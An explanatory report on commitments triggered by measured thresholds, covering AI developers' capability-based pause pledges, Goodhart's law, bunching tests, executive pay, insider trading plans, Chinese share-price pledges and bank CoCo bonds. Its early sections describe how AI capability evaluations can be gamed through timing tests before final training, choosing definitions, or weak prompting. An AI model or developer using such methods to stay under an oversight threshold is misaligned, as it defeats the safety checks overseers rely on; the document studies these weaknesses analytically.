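# Commitments triggered by a measured threshold, and how the measurement can be manipulated

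## How a trigger-based commitment works and how its indicator can be moved

A trigger-based commitment is a promise or rule that a stated action will follow if a measured variable crosses a stated threshold. Some banks issue bonds that convert into shares when the bank's capital falls below a set share of its assets. A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may promise to pause work on a model whose score on a test of dangerous abilities reaches a set mark. Some pay contracts, default insurance and pollution rules take the same form. The action usually takes money or freedom from somebody, or brings somebody a payment, so the people affected care whether the measured value crosses the threshold, and some of them can influence the measurement.

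### The parts of a trigger

The indicator is the variable being measured, such as a bank's capital ratio or an AI model's test score. It stands in for the target, which is the condition people care about, such as whether the bank can pay its debts or whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which action is required. The measurer is whoever measures the indicator, and is often the same party that has to act on the result. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that AI companies often rely on private in-house tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

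Most commitments also leave some room for discretion. According to a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies matched particular safeguards to particular levels of model ability, while Google DeepMind's let the company choose safeguards case by case. Many commitments have an exit clause too. The primer suggests one that would let an AI company stop complying if a rival outside the commitment came close to building more capable models.

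The primer calls promises of this kind "if-then commitments", a term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses. These commitments are common in the industry. According to Anterola and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR looked at twelve published safety policies in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight.

Trigger-based commitments appeal partly because people can agree on a trigger while they disagree about whether or when it will be reached. For example, a commitment might require strong safeguards once AI can coach a novice through making a biological weapon. Someone who expects this next year can sign because the safeguards would come soon, and someone who thinks it will never happen can sign because they expect to pay for little beyond some testing. A trigger also saves time in an emergency, because people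 have already agreed what to do. And it can make a promise more credible, because outsiders can compare a published measurement with a published threshold, whereas it is very hard to show that someone has broken a promise to act "if the risks become serious".

But that credibility depends on the measurement. The less discretion a promisor keeps over the action, the more it can gain by influencing the measurement.

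### Basis risk and honest error

An indicator can disagree with its target even when nobody cheats. In finance, the chance of this is called basis risk. The action may be triggered when it isn't needed, or not triggered when it is. Both errors can occur in AI testing. A model can score low because the testers prompted it badly or gave it no tools, then show the ability when a more skilled user tries. It can also score high because it memorised similar problems during training. The Carnegie Endowment primer adds that most tests set tasks easier than the feat people fear. A low score on them is therefore fairly good evidence of safety, but a high score is much weaker evidence of danger.

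One remedy is a buffer, which makes the action due when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near. This reduces missed alarms but adds false ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that the developers could not rule out that further testing would show that a model had crossed a threshold. If a commitment requires action whenever a developer cannot rule out that a threshold has been crossed, imprecise tests make the action due sooner.

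Honest error does not depend on where the threshold is, which helps to distinguish it from manipulation. If a regulator moved the threshold by five points, a faulty instrument would keep producing the same errors, but people manipulating their readings would start adjusting them to suit the new threshold.

### Ways to move a reading

Real manipulation means changing the underlying activity so that a correct measurement falls on the preferred side of the threshold. For example, American employment discrimination law covers only firms with 15 or more employees. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, mentions that an owner who would otherwise hire 15, 16 or 17 people might stop at 14 to avoid lawsuits, in which case the headcount is still accurate. Whether anyone should object to real manipulation depends on how closely the indicator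 follows the target. A bank that raises capital to keep its capital ratio above the threshold has moved the indicator, but it has also become safer.

Reporting manipulation changes the indicator's reading but not the activity it measures. Before New York reformed its grading procedures in 2012, teachers marking high school exit exams nudged scores to just above the pass mark, although the students knew no more than before.

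A third way is timing, which leaves each reading correct for the moment it was taken. A developer can run its tests before the last round of training, and a firm can pay down debt shortly before the reporting date and borrow again afterwards.

The choice of definition can also affect whether a threshold is crossed. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds that AI companies set for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's depended on added expected harm at severe scale, while OpenAI's "High" level depended on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended network. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Nothing suggests that either company chose its definition to get a convenient result. But a party free to choose among definitions can pick the one that gives the result it wants, and outsiders would find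 this very hard to distinguish from an ordinary exercise of judgment.

Finally, the party that wrote the rule may be able to revise the threshold while the reading stays the same. An open revision deceives nobody and may well be right, since people do learn that an early test was poor. But it affects the action in the same way as a shifted reading, which is a reason to record revisions separately and not to treat them all as cheating or all as routine updates.

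All of these can be used to prevent the action or to trigger it. The best-known story of people triggering it, possibly a legend, is that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

### When manipulation pays

A simple model gives a fair idea of who will manipulate. Suppose an actor gains B if the reading falls on the preferred side, and that shifting the reading by d points costs (k/2)d². The square means that each further point costs more than the one before, and k sets how steeply the cost climbs. The actor manipulates if the gain exceeds the cost:

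B > (k/2)d², which is the same as d < √(2B/k).

Take B = 8 and k = 1. Anyone whose honest reading lies within √(2B/k) = 4 points of the threshold manipulates. An actor 3 points short loses 4.5 by manipulating and gains 8, for a net gain of 3.5. An actor 5 points short would lose 12.5 to gain 8, and so does not manipulate. B has to quadruple to double the width of this band. An expected penalty F for manipulating by any distance shrinks the band to √(2(B − F)/k). It is 2 points wide when F = 6 and disappears when F = 8.

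Nobody in this model moves further than necessary, because going past the threshold brings no extra benefit. Suppose the threshold is 100, everyone wants to reach it, and honest readings are spread evenly along the scale, ten per point. The 40 actors between 96 and 100 move to exactly 100. This leaves a gap between 96 and 100 and 40 extra readings at the threshold, a pattern called bunching.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove a general version. The cost can be any function that is continuous, zero for no change, and rising with distance, not just a quadratic one. If perfectly informed actors of this kind respond to a cut-off at all, the distribution of readings must have a break, with no readings just short of the cut-off.

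They present this as an objection to the model, since real data often don't fit it. American lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as the cut-off for their best loans, yet the distribution of scores from 2003 shows no jump at 620. Yelp, the review site, rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a motive to post fake reviews when their rating is just below a rounding point, but the ratings show no significant jump there either. The New York exam scores did show a jump, which disappeared after the 2012 reforms. The difference seems to be how precisely people can control the score. A teacher knows the pass mark and can set an exam score exactly, while a borrower can only push a credit score roughly in the right direction.

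Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a model in which each actor aims at the threshold with some random error, which spreads out the spike. People also misjudge the rule. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) models actors with biased perceptions of it, who overshoot, fall short, give up when they could have succeeded, or make changes they did not need. So the distribution can be smooth even when there is a lot of manipulation, if people do it imprecisely.

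### Testing for bunching

McCrary explains how to detect sorting with the example of a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give those in room A a drug and those in room B a placebo. If patients find out and some switch to room A, it will be crowded. A density test checks for the same crowding on one side of a threshold. The analyst draws a histogram with narrow bars, none of which crosses the threshold, then smooths the bars separately on each side and estimates the height of each curve at the threshold. The test statistic is the difference between the logarithms of those heights. Without manipulation, it should be close to zero.

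McCrary tried this on the US House of Representatives. The Democratic share of the vote in House elections, which no party can control precisely, showed no jump at 50 percent. Roll-call votes inside the House, where leaders can count supporters and make deals beforehand, showed a strong jump there.

A cruder test counts the readings very close to the line, which without manipulation should fall on either side about equally often. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019), a textbook on studies that compare cases just above and just below a cut-off, gives an example with 53 of 100 nearby cases on one side. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 62 percent of the time, so the count is not evidence of manipulation. In the worked example above, 80 readings within 4 points of the line would be on the good side and none on the other.

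Statisticians are still improving these tests. *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings* (Firmin, 2026) compares the gaps between neighbouring readings on each side of the threshold, which are narrower where readings crowd together. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) extends the coin-toss idea to rules with several indicators, where the threshold is a boundary line and manipulation may occur along only part of it.

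Even a good test needs many readings to compare, so it suits exam scores or daily pollution figures but is useless for a single bank in a single crisis, or for a developer that will reach a given capability threshold once. It also detects manipulation only when people push readings in one direction. McCrary imagines teachers who know which pupils would benefit from summer school. They fail some pupils who had just passed and pass an equal number who had just failed. The changes cancel out, so the histogram stays smooth even though the teachers have decided every close case.

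A jump does not show which method firms used, because firms stopping at 14 employees and firms lying about the fifteenth would produce the same histogram. It also does not give an exact amount of manipulation. To measure that, an analyst has to compare the observed distribution with the one that would have existed without the threshold. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) explains that analysts cannot learn the shape of that second distribution inside the bunching zone from the data. They have to assume it, usually by extending a curve from the readings further out.

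Researchers have often drawn stronger conclusions from a passed test than it supports. The usual procedure assumes there is no jump unless the data strongly indicate one, so a small or noisy sample passes easily. Fitzgerald (2024) instead tested whether the data could rule out a large jump, using 45 tests on data from 36 publications. Over 44 percent of these tests could not rule out a jump of 50 percent.

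### Goodhart's law

The general worry about using a measurement to control something is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England. In 1970 the Bank published estimates showing a fairly stable relation between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. Officials drew on these estimates when they lifted direct limits on bank lending in 1971, but within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred. Other countries had similar trouble, and the measure the central bank had chosen almost always failed worst. In a 1975 paper, reprinted in a later collection as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart wrote, half as a joke, that a stable pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes."

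Goodhart's law is best known in the form "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace that wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. "Target" there means the number people aim at. This report calls that number the indicator and uses "target" for the condition it is meant to measure. Campbell's law, which may be older, is more relevant to triggers: the more weight social decisions place on a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it.

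The most widely used classification, from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), distinguishes four forms of the law. Manheim and Garrabrant set it out for a regulator that accepts any case whose reading exceeds a threshold.

- **Regressional.** The reading is the target plus noise, so picking high readings also picks lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If target and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a reading two points above average implies a target only one point above average.
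- **Extremal.** The relation held in the range where people observed it and fails outside. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- **Causal.** The regulator intervenes on the indicator and breaks its link with the target, as when a school authority alters grades to raise the pass rate.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody with other goals exploits the regulator's choice of indicator. The cobra breeders belong here.

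For a trigger, the regressional and extremal forms are kinds of basis risk, and they can occur without anyone manipulating the indicator. Deliberate manipulation by the party under the rule is the adversarial form. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the classification, objects that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful and that the regressional form does not resemble anything Goodhart was talking about. Both objections seem fair. Goodhart's point was that using the data for control did the damage, but the noise behind the regressional form was there before anyone used the data that way.

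El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, under which pushing the indicator ever higher stops helping the target, from a strong form, under which it harms the target. Which form applies depends on how often the gap between indicator and target is enormous. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) add a benign case, in which target and error both follow bell curves and the target varies more. Higher readings then continue to imply a higher target, even though reading and target are almost uncorrelated among the very highest readings. This can reverse when rare, huge errors are possible. In an example they construct, the highest readings consist almost entirely of error, and the target falls towards its minimum as the reading rises. A reading far beyond a threshold can therefore be weaker evidence of a high target than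 one slightly beyond it. Neither case in the 2025 paper includes deliberate manipulation by an opponent.

### When the indicator reacts to the expected action

A market price poses a separate problem, even if every trader is honest. If traders expect a trigger to bring about an action that changes the value of what they are trading, the price already includes the effect of that action.

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) uses the case of a board that watches its company's share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. A middling price may mean that the chief executive is adequate, or that the chief executive is bad and traders expect a replacement soon. In a made-up example, the shares are worth the chief executive's quality on a scale from 0 to 10, and a replacement adds 3. A board that could observe quality directly would replace anyone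 below 5. The price is 7 for a chief executive of quality 4, because traders foresee the replacement, and it is also 7 for one of quality 7, because traders expect the board to keep them.

A mechanical trigger makes the problem worse, because there may be no price consistent with the action it would trigger. Suppose the board promises to replace the chief executive whenever the price falls below 5, and quality is 4. If traders expect a replacement, the price is 7, so the board does not act. If they expect no replacement, the price is 4, so the board replaces the chief executive. Either way, their expectation is wrong. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found the same problem in central banking. A policy tied strictly to private inflation forecasts typically leaves no consistent equilibrium, because the forecasts would have to account for the policy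 they trigger.

Oskar Morgenstern raised this puzzle in 1928, arguing that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts how economists in the 1950s responded by using fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence the outcome and still come true. The standard theorems apply only when the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast. A hard threshold makes the outcome jump, which is why the board in the example gets stuck. Computer scientists now study predictions that alter what they predict, which they call performative prediction, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating the subject as just another name for Goodhart's law.

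According to Bond and colleagues, a board with a fairly precise independent view of the chief executive can tell which of the two meanings a price of 7 has. With a vaguer view it may intervene too often or too rarely, and with a poor one it cannot learn what it needs from the price. Market triggers thus work best for people who already have good information and so need them least. Bond and Goldstein (2015) show in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* that a government can sometimes do better by committing in advance to rely less on market prices, because heavy reliance can reduce the information that trading puts into them.

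## Share price triggers in company pay, trading plans and price-support pledges

Companies and their executives make several kinds of commitments that depend on the company's share price. A chief executive may receive shares once the company's market value reaches a goal, or may instruct a broker to sell only above a minimum price. Chinese companies promise at listing to support their shares if the price stays too low. Some small companies issue debt that converts into more shares the further the price falls. The stock exchange publishes the price, so nobody can simply misreport it. But executives can influence the price, because they choose when to release news and have some freedom in how they account for results. A large investor can also sometimes buy or sell enough to shift a day's closing price.

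### Pay that depends on market value

Most share awards to executives vest after a period of service, at which point the executive gains the right to the shares. A price-vesting award also requires the share price or the company's total market value to reach a set level. Tesla has granted two very large awards of this kind to its chief executive, Elon Musk.

Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2018), a notice to investors, describes a pay award to Elon Musk that depended on the company's market value. It gave him options to buy about 20.3 million shares, or 12 percent of the company at the time, in 12 equal parts. The first part required a market value of $100 billion, and each later part required another $50 billion, up to $650 billion. Tesla's average market value had to reach the goal over both the previous six calendar months and the previous 30 calendar days. Each part also required an operational goal,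 such as $20 billion of revenue over four quarters.

Six months contain about 126 trading days, so the price would have to rise by about 126 percent in a single day to raise the longer average by 1 percent that day. The shorter average keeps a goal from being met when the shares did well for months but have just slumped. However, the averages had to reach each of Tesla's market value goals only once in ten years, after which that goal counted as met for good. Musk had to hold the shares for five years after exercising the options, which made a brief rise less valuable.

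Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so a company could also increase it by issuing shares to buy another business. Both Tesla awards therefore raise the remaining goals after a large acquisition. Both also stop using the averages if somebody takes over Tesla. Under the 2025 award, the board would then use the higher of the takeover price and the last closing price before the deal, so a single day's close could in principle decide how many shares Musk receives.

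The 2025 award covers about 424 million shares, and its market value goals run from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion. According to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), it uses the same two averages, and each successive part requires one more operational goal, such as delivering a million robots. If something outside Tesla's control, such as a new law, seriously hinders one of the newer product goals, Musk could earn a part after three years without the full number of operational goals. The market value would then also have to meet the goal on a one-year average. Directors without a personal interest in the award have some discretion in deciding whether Tesla has met the goals.

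Tesla's *Form 10-K/A* reports that by spring 2026 Musk had earned none of the 2025 award, but Tesla had met all the goals in the 2018 one. A Delaware court had struck down the 2018 award in a dispute over how the company approved it, and the state's Supreme Court reinstated it in December 2025. Tesla was worth about $59 billion when it made the 2018 award. Well-timed announcements could hardly explain a more than tenfold rise that lasted for months. They could affect the date on which an average crossed a particular goal, but one company's history can't show whether they did.

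### Results just above the goal

Testing for manipulation requires data on many companies with known goals, and the best such data concern accounting goals. *Compensation goals and firm performance* (Bennett, Bettis and colleagues, 2017) compared the goals in executives' pay contracts with the results their companies later reported. Disproportionately many companies narrowly beat a goal rather than narrowly missing it.

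A 2016 draft of *Compensation goals and firm performance* covers 5,810 grants at 974 large American companies. McCrary's density test showed a clear jump in the number of results at the goal for earnings per share, but no statistically significant jump for sales or profit. A simpler comparison of the number of results just above and just below the goal showed more above it for all three measures, although the excess was very small for profit.

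Companies that narrowly beat an earnings goal had higher abnormal accruals than companies that narrowly missed, which suggests reporting manipulation. Accruals are accounting entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash, and unusually high ones can be a sign that managers are making results look better than they are. The companies that narrowly beat the goal also had smaller changes in research spending, which suggests real manipulation, meaning changes to business decisions rather than to the accounts.

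Effort could also explain the bunching, because managers who can see that they are slightly short may work harder in the last few weeks. The draft acknowledges that it cannot observe effort and that its comparisons do not prove cause. It found no bunching when the goal was to outperform other companies, whose results nobody knows until the period ends. Both explanations fit that finding, since managers who don't know the target can't manipulate results or add work to just reach it. The accruals are harder to explain by effort, so at least some manipulation seems likely.

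Most of these contracts had no jump in pay at the target, so managers may have had other reasons to aim for it. Chief executives who missed their targets were more likely to lose their jobs. Boards also tended to set higher targets after good results, which gave managers a reason not to beat a target by much.

### Good news in vesting months

Executives have less direct control over a share price than over accounts, but they can choose when to announce things. *Strategic news releases in equity vesting months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) examines awards that vest on a set date, whatever the price. Boards had set the dates several years earlier, so current events are unlikely to have influenced them. Companies released 20 percent more discretionary news, whose timing they could choose, in months when a chief executive was expected to sell newly vested shares. The additional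 news was positive, and news that companies could not time did not increase.

The share price rose temporarily, and a 2014 draft of *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* also reports that chief executives sold shares soon after the announcements. This is good evidence that the announcements were deliberately timed, although the news may all have been true.

This evidence is weaker for awards with long averaging periods. If favourable news raises a share price by 3 percent for ten trading days, an executive who sells during those days gets the full 3 percent. A 30-day average, which covers about 21 trading days, rises by about 1.4 percent, and a six-month average by only 0.2 percent.

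### Trading plans with price limits

Executives often know important things about their company that the public does not, so they can face charges of insider trading when they sell shares. Rule 10b5-1, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, gives them a defence if they sell under a plan written when they had no important inside information. The plan tells a broker when to sell, and the broker can follow it even if the executive later learns something important.

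A trading plan can use a minimum share price as the trigger for sales. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a 2006 plan in which the chairman of Datalink Corporation arranged to sell up to 30,000 shares in each monthly selling period, but only at $3.00 or more.

Under the original rule, an executive could also cancel a plan at any time, even after learning inside information. Larcker and colleagues give the example of a drug company executive who schedules a sale shortly before the results of a trial. If the executive learns that the results are good, they can cancel and sell later at a higher price, and if the results are bad, they can let the sale go ahead. The executive profits by choosing whether to keep the commitment, without having to influence the share price.

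Larcker and colleagues examined 20,595 plans under which executives sold $105.3 billion of shares between January 2016 and May 2020. When the first sale came within 30 days of the plan's adoption, the shares underperformed their industry by 2.5 percent over the next six months. The gap was 1.5 percent for waits of 30 to 60 days and disappeared for longer waits. Shares also underperformed their industry after sales made before the company announced results for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan.

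This pattern suggests that some executives adopted plans when they already knew of bad news, though Larcker and colleagues note that it does not prove any particular sale improper. The evidence concerns when executives set the trigger and does not show that they moved the price across it.

*When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?* (Fich, Parrino and Tran, 2023) bears more directly on price limits. It covers 13,930 sales by chief executives from 2013 to 2020, of which 8,554 took place under plans. Fich, Parrino and Tran looked for executives who sold at regular intervals and then skipped a sale, and found 85 such gaps. On average, the shares fell by 1.32 percent in the 20 trading days before a skipped sale and rose by 1.61 percent in the 20 days after it, adjusted for overall market movements.

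A price limit could explain the fall without any misconduct, since a broker skips the sale when the price drops below the limit. The later rise is more suspicious because it suggests that some executives cancelled sales because they expected a recovery. But there were only 85 cases, and Fich and colleagues could not tell whether a cancellation or a price limit had caused a particular gap, since companies rarely disclosed either.

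They also found that accruals grew more in the year before planned sales than before other sales, especially when the chief executive had a lot of money at stake. Someone who cannot easily change the date of a sale has more reason to try to raise the share price. However, companies whose chief executives used plans also had better growth prospects, and growth can increase accruals without any manipulation.

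### The 2022 amendments

The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022. Directors and officers must now wait 90 to 120 days between adopting a plan and making the first trade, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *SEC changes requirements for rule 10b51 plans*. Within that range, the wait ends 90 days after adoption or two business days after the company publishes its quarterly or annual report, whichever is later. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (2025), insiders must also state in writing that they have no important inside information, and must act in good faith while the plan runs.

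Companies must now disclose when directors and officers adopt or terminate trading plans, which makes selective cancellation easier to spot. But they do not have to disclose the plans' price limits, so outsiders cannot readily check whether share prices tend to rise just past the level at which an executive's sales begin.

Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, found that insiders waited longer to trade after the change and made fewer opportunistic sales under plans before price falls and disappointing earnings. According to a summary of the study in Charles River Associates' *Insider Trading Market Manipulation Literature Watch 2025Q3* (2025), trades now cluster just after the 90-day mark. Obeying the rule would by itself produce this bunching, because an executive who would have sold on day 40 has to wait, and many will sell as soon as they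 can.

The effect on insiders' profits is less clear. *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading* (Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten, 2025) linked 158,000 sales by executives to the dates of their trading plans. Before the reform, trades that used the loopholes earned substantial abnormal returns, but executives' abnormal returns did not decline after the reform closed the loopholes. Many executives may already have been restraining themselves, or they may have switched to opportunistic trades that the new rule only just allows.

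The two findings may be compatible, because executives could make fewer suspicious sales of one kind and more of another. *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, a commentary on Kim and colleagues' work, points out that their evidence does not establish what caused the improvement they found, so the waiting period may not account for all of it.

### China's price-support pledge

In November 2013 the China Securities Regulatory Commission announced reforms to new share listings. The reforms required a company going public to publish a plan for supporting its share price if the price fell below net assets per share within three years of listing. Net assets per share are what the company owns minus what it owes, divided by the number of shares.

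Each company writes its own terms, but the pledge typically takes effect after the shares close below net assets per share, as given in the latest audited accounts, for 20 trading days in a row. The company may then buy back shares, or the controlling shareholder, directors and senior managers may buy some with their own money. Plans usually cap the amounts, for example at a percentage of a manager's pay, and let the buyers stop once the price has recovered.

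The same reforms created a second trigger based on the offer price, at which the company first sold its shares. Controlling shareholders, and directors and senior managers who own shares, must promise not to sell for a set period after listing. That period grows by at least six months if the shares close below the offer price on 20 trading days in a row during the first six months, or if they are below it at the end of those six months. A single close at or above the offer price can interrupt the 20-day run, and another at the end of the six months can prevent the second condition from being met.

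Banks are particularly likely to trigger the price-support pledge, because Chinese bank shares have often traded below net assets. The effect of the purchases is hard to judge, because they begin after about four weeks of low prices, when some shares would recover anyway, and because purchases limited by managers' salaries are tiny compared with the value of a large bank. The pledge can also affect the price before any pledged purchases, because investors who expect support may bid the shares above the threshold, and then no support is required. Bond and colleagues described the same circular problem for boards that watch the share price.

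### How one closing price can restart the count

Suppose a company has net assets of ¥10 per share and has pledged to act after 20 consecutive closes below that level. Its shares close at ¥9.50 on each of the first 18 days. On day 19 somebody buys heavily near the end of trading, and the shares close at ¥10.01. On day 20 they return to ¥9.50 and stay there. The count restarts that day, so the pledge cannot take effect before day 39.

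The buyer had to raise the price by about 5.4 percent for one close. Doing this once every 20 trading days would postpone the pledge indefinitely. With about 240 trading days in a year, 36 such closes would postpone it for the full three years, even though the shares would close below the threshold on 95 percent of trading days.

Now suppose the company must act when the average of the last 20 closes is below ¥10. On day 20 the average is (19 × 9.50 + 10.01)/20, or about ¥9.53, so the company has to act. To prevent this by raising only one close, the buyer would have to push it to ¥19.50, more than double the usual price. The buyer could not do this because main-board shares in China can generally rise by no more than 10 percent in a day.

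The average has a drawback too. If the shares close at ¥10.10 for 15 days and at ¥9.60 for the next five, the average is ¥9.975 and the company must act after only one bad week. Such a brief dip would not trigger the consecutive-days rule.

A run can be broken without manipulation, since a share trading just below the threshold will sometimes close above it by chance or because the company has announced real good news. If companies were breaking runs on purpose, runs would probably end unusually often in the last few days before day 20, and the price would fall back soon afterwards. Unusual buying in the final minutes of trading would be further evidence, particularly if the buyer had links to somebody who would otherwise have to pay for support. Manipulating a closing price is illegal in China, but an investigator would have to distinguish it from an ordinary purchase.

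### Convertibles with a floating price

A convertible security is usually a loan or preferred share that its holder can exchange for ordinary shares. A standard convertible fixes the number of ordinary shares, so the holder benefits when their price rises. In a floating-price convertible, the number depends on the market price around the time of conversion, usually with a discount. Every fall in that price increases the number of shares the holder receives, so there is no single threshold.

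Suppose an investor lends $1 million to a company with 10 million shares and may convert the loan into shares at 20 percent below the market price.

| Market price | Conversion price | New shares | Value to the investor | Existing owners' stake afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1.00 | $0.80 | 1.25 million | $1.25 million | 89% |
| $0.50 | $0.40 | 2.5 million | $1.25 million | 80% |
| $0.10 | $0.08 | 12.5 million | $1.25 million | 44% |

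The value in the fourth column stays the same, so the investor has little reason to fear a falling price. The investor can even profit from one by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and returning them later. Suppose the investor shorts 1 million shares at $1.00 and the price falls to $0.50. The investor now receives 2.5 million shares on conversion. After returning 1 million to the lender, the investor has 1.5 million shares worth $750,000 and the $1 million from the short sale, for a total of $1.75 million. Without the short sale, the investor would have $1.25 million.

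The short sales and the expectation of many new shares can both help to push the price down. Each fall then allows the investor to claim more shares, which is why people call these securities "death spiral" convertibles. Hillion and Vermaelen (2004), in *Death Spiral Convertibles*, studied American companies that issued them in the 1990s and found that the companies' shares generally performed very badly over the following year. They argued that faulty contract design encouraged short selling.

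But companies often accept these terms because nobody will lend to them on better ones, and the shares of a company in that much trouble may well fall anyway. Investors may also sell short to reduce their risk. The poor returns are therefore consistent with manipulation but don't show how much of it there was. Trading records around the conversion date would be more informative, because investors gain most from a low price on the days that determine the number of shares they receive.

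In 2003 the SEC accused Rhino Advisors, an investment adviser, of short selling shares in Sedona Corporation, a small software company, to lower the price before a client converted its securities into shares. Rhino paid a $1 million penalty to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

Some contracts forbid the investor to sell short, set a minimum conversion price or limit the number of new shares. In the example, a minimum conversion price of $0.40 would limit the investor to 2.5 million shares. If the market price fell to $0.10, those shares would be worth $250,000. The investor would therefore have a reason to care about the price again. The investor would probably also ask for a higher interest rate or a larger discount for taking that risk.

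## Bank bonds that convert or are written off when a bank weakens

A contingent convertible bond, or CoCo, is a bank bond that turns into shares, or loses its value, when a trigger shows that the bank is in trouble. Unlike investors in the floating-price convertibles of small companies, who usually choose when to convert, CoCo holders must accept conversion when the trigger is met, usually at a time when they would much rather keep the bond. In exchange, they receive more interest than ordinary bonds pay.

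The economist Mark Flannery proposed these bonds in 2005, and the British bank Lloyds issued the first in 2009, after governments had spent heavily on rescuing banks. By 2015, banks had raised more than $360 billion through over 300 issues, according to *A Reexamination of Contingent Convertibles with Stock Price Triggers* (Pennacchi and Tchistyi, 2015).

A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. Losses reduce capital first, and once it is gone the bank cannot repay everybody. Suppose a bank has assets of 98 and debts of 90, so its capital is 8. If 10 of the debt turns into shares, its debts fall to 80 and its capital rises to 18. The bank receives no new cash, but it can now bear larger losses before it fails. It also gets this capital when selling new shares would be hardest. Prescott (2011), in *Contingent Capital*, adds that an automatic trigger can force action when regulators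 might prefer to wait, but considers the trigger the weak point of the idea.

### Capital ratios, supervisors and share prices

The trigger for most CoCos is a capital ratio, which is the bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. The weights make a risky loan count for more than a safe government bond. Lloyds's first CoCos convert if this ratio falls to 5 percent.

The bank's managers calculate the ratio, and they can raise it without making the bank safer, for example by valuing assets generously. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, used a transaction called Repo 105 to record short-term borrowing as a sale of securities. This removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of a quarter, and Lehman took the securities back a few days later.

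Accounts can also be slow to show trouble. Since 1991 American law has required regulators to restrict or close a bank whose capital falls below set levels, which should have kept losses small. Prescott calculates that the deposit insurance fund's losses in the financial crisis were still about 12 percent of failed banks' assets, or 24 percent excluding Washington Mutual, a very large bank whose sale cost the fund nothing. Washington Mutual ran out of cash while its capital ratio still counted as healthy.

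Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England compared large banks that failed or needed public help after Lehman's collapse with large banks that did not. Pennacchi and Tchistyi report that the two groups had almost the same average capital ratio beforehand. Shortly before Lehman failed, the troubled banks' ratio was slightly higher, but their market value had fallen a long way. Pennacchi and Tchistyi also cite three studies in which distressed banks manipulated their capital ratios upwards.

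A supervisor could decide instead. Supervisors see confidential information and can consider anything relevant, but they may hesitate for fear of a false alarm or because of political pressure. Many economists have therefore preferred a trigger based on the share price, which is public, changes by the minute and does not depend on the bank's accountants. But the share price also depends on whether traders expect the bond to convert.

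### A worked example

Suppose a bank owes 80 to ordinary lenders and 10 to the holders of a CoCo, and has 10 shares. The CoCo converts into m new shares if the share price is 1 or less. All the debts fall due today, and every trader knows the value of the assets, A. The formulas come from Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger*:

Price without conversion = (A − 90)/10

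Price with conversion = (A − 80)/(10 + m)

Traders' expectations have to agree with the rule, so the resulting price must be above 1 if they expect no conversion and 1 or less if they expect conversion.

| New shares (m) | Assets (A) | Price without conversion | Price with conversion | What is consistent with the rule |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 20 | 105 | 1.50 | 0.83 | Both |
| 5 | 98 | 0.80 | 1.20 | Neither |
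| 10 | 105 | 1.50 | 1.25 | No conversion |
| 10 | 98 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Conversion |

With 20 new shares and assets of 105, whether the bond converts depends on what traders expect. If they expect it to survive, each share is worth 1.50 and the bond survives. If they expect it to convert, each share is worth 0.83 and the bond converts. Economists call these possible outcomes multiple equilibria, and they exist whenever the assets are worth more than 100 but no more than 110.

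If conversion creates 5 new shares and the assets are worth 98, no share price is consistent with what traders expect about conversion. Traders who expect no conversion will pay 0.80 a share, which triggers conversion, while those who expect conversion will pay 1.20, which prevents it. The same problem arises whenever the assets are worth more than 95 but no more than 100.

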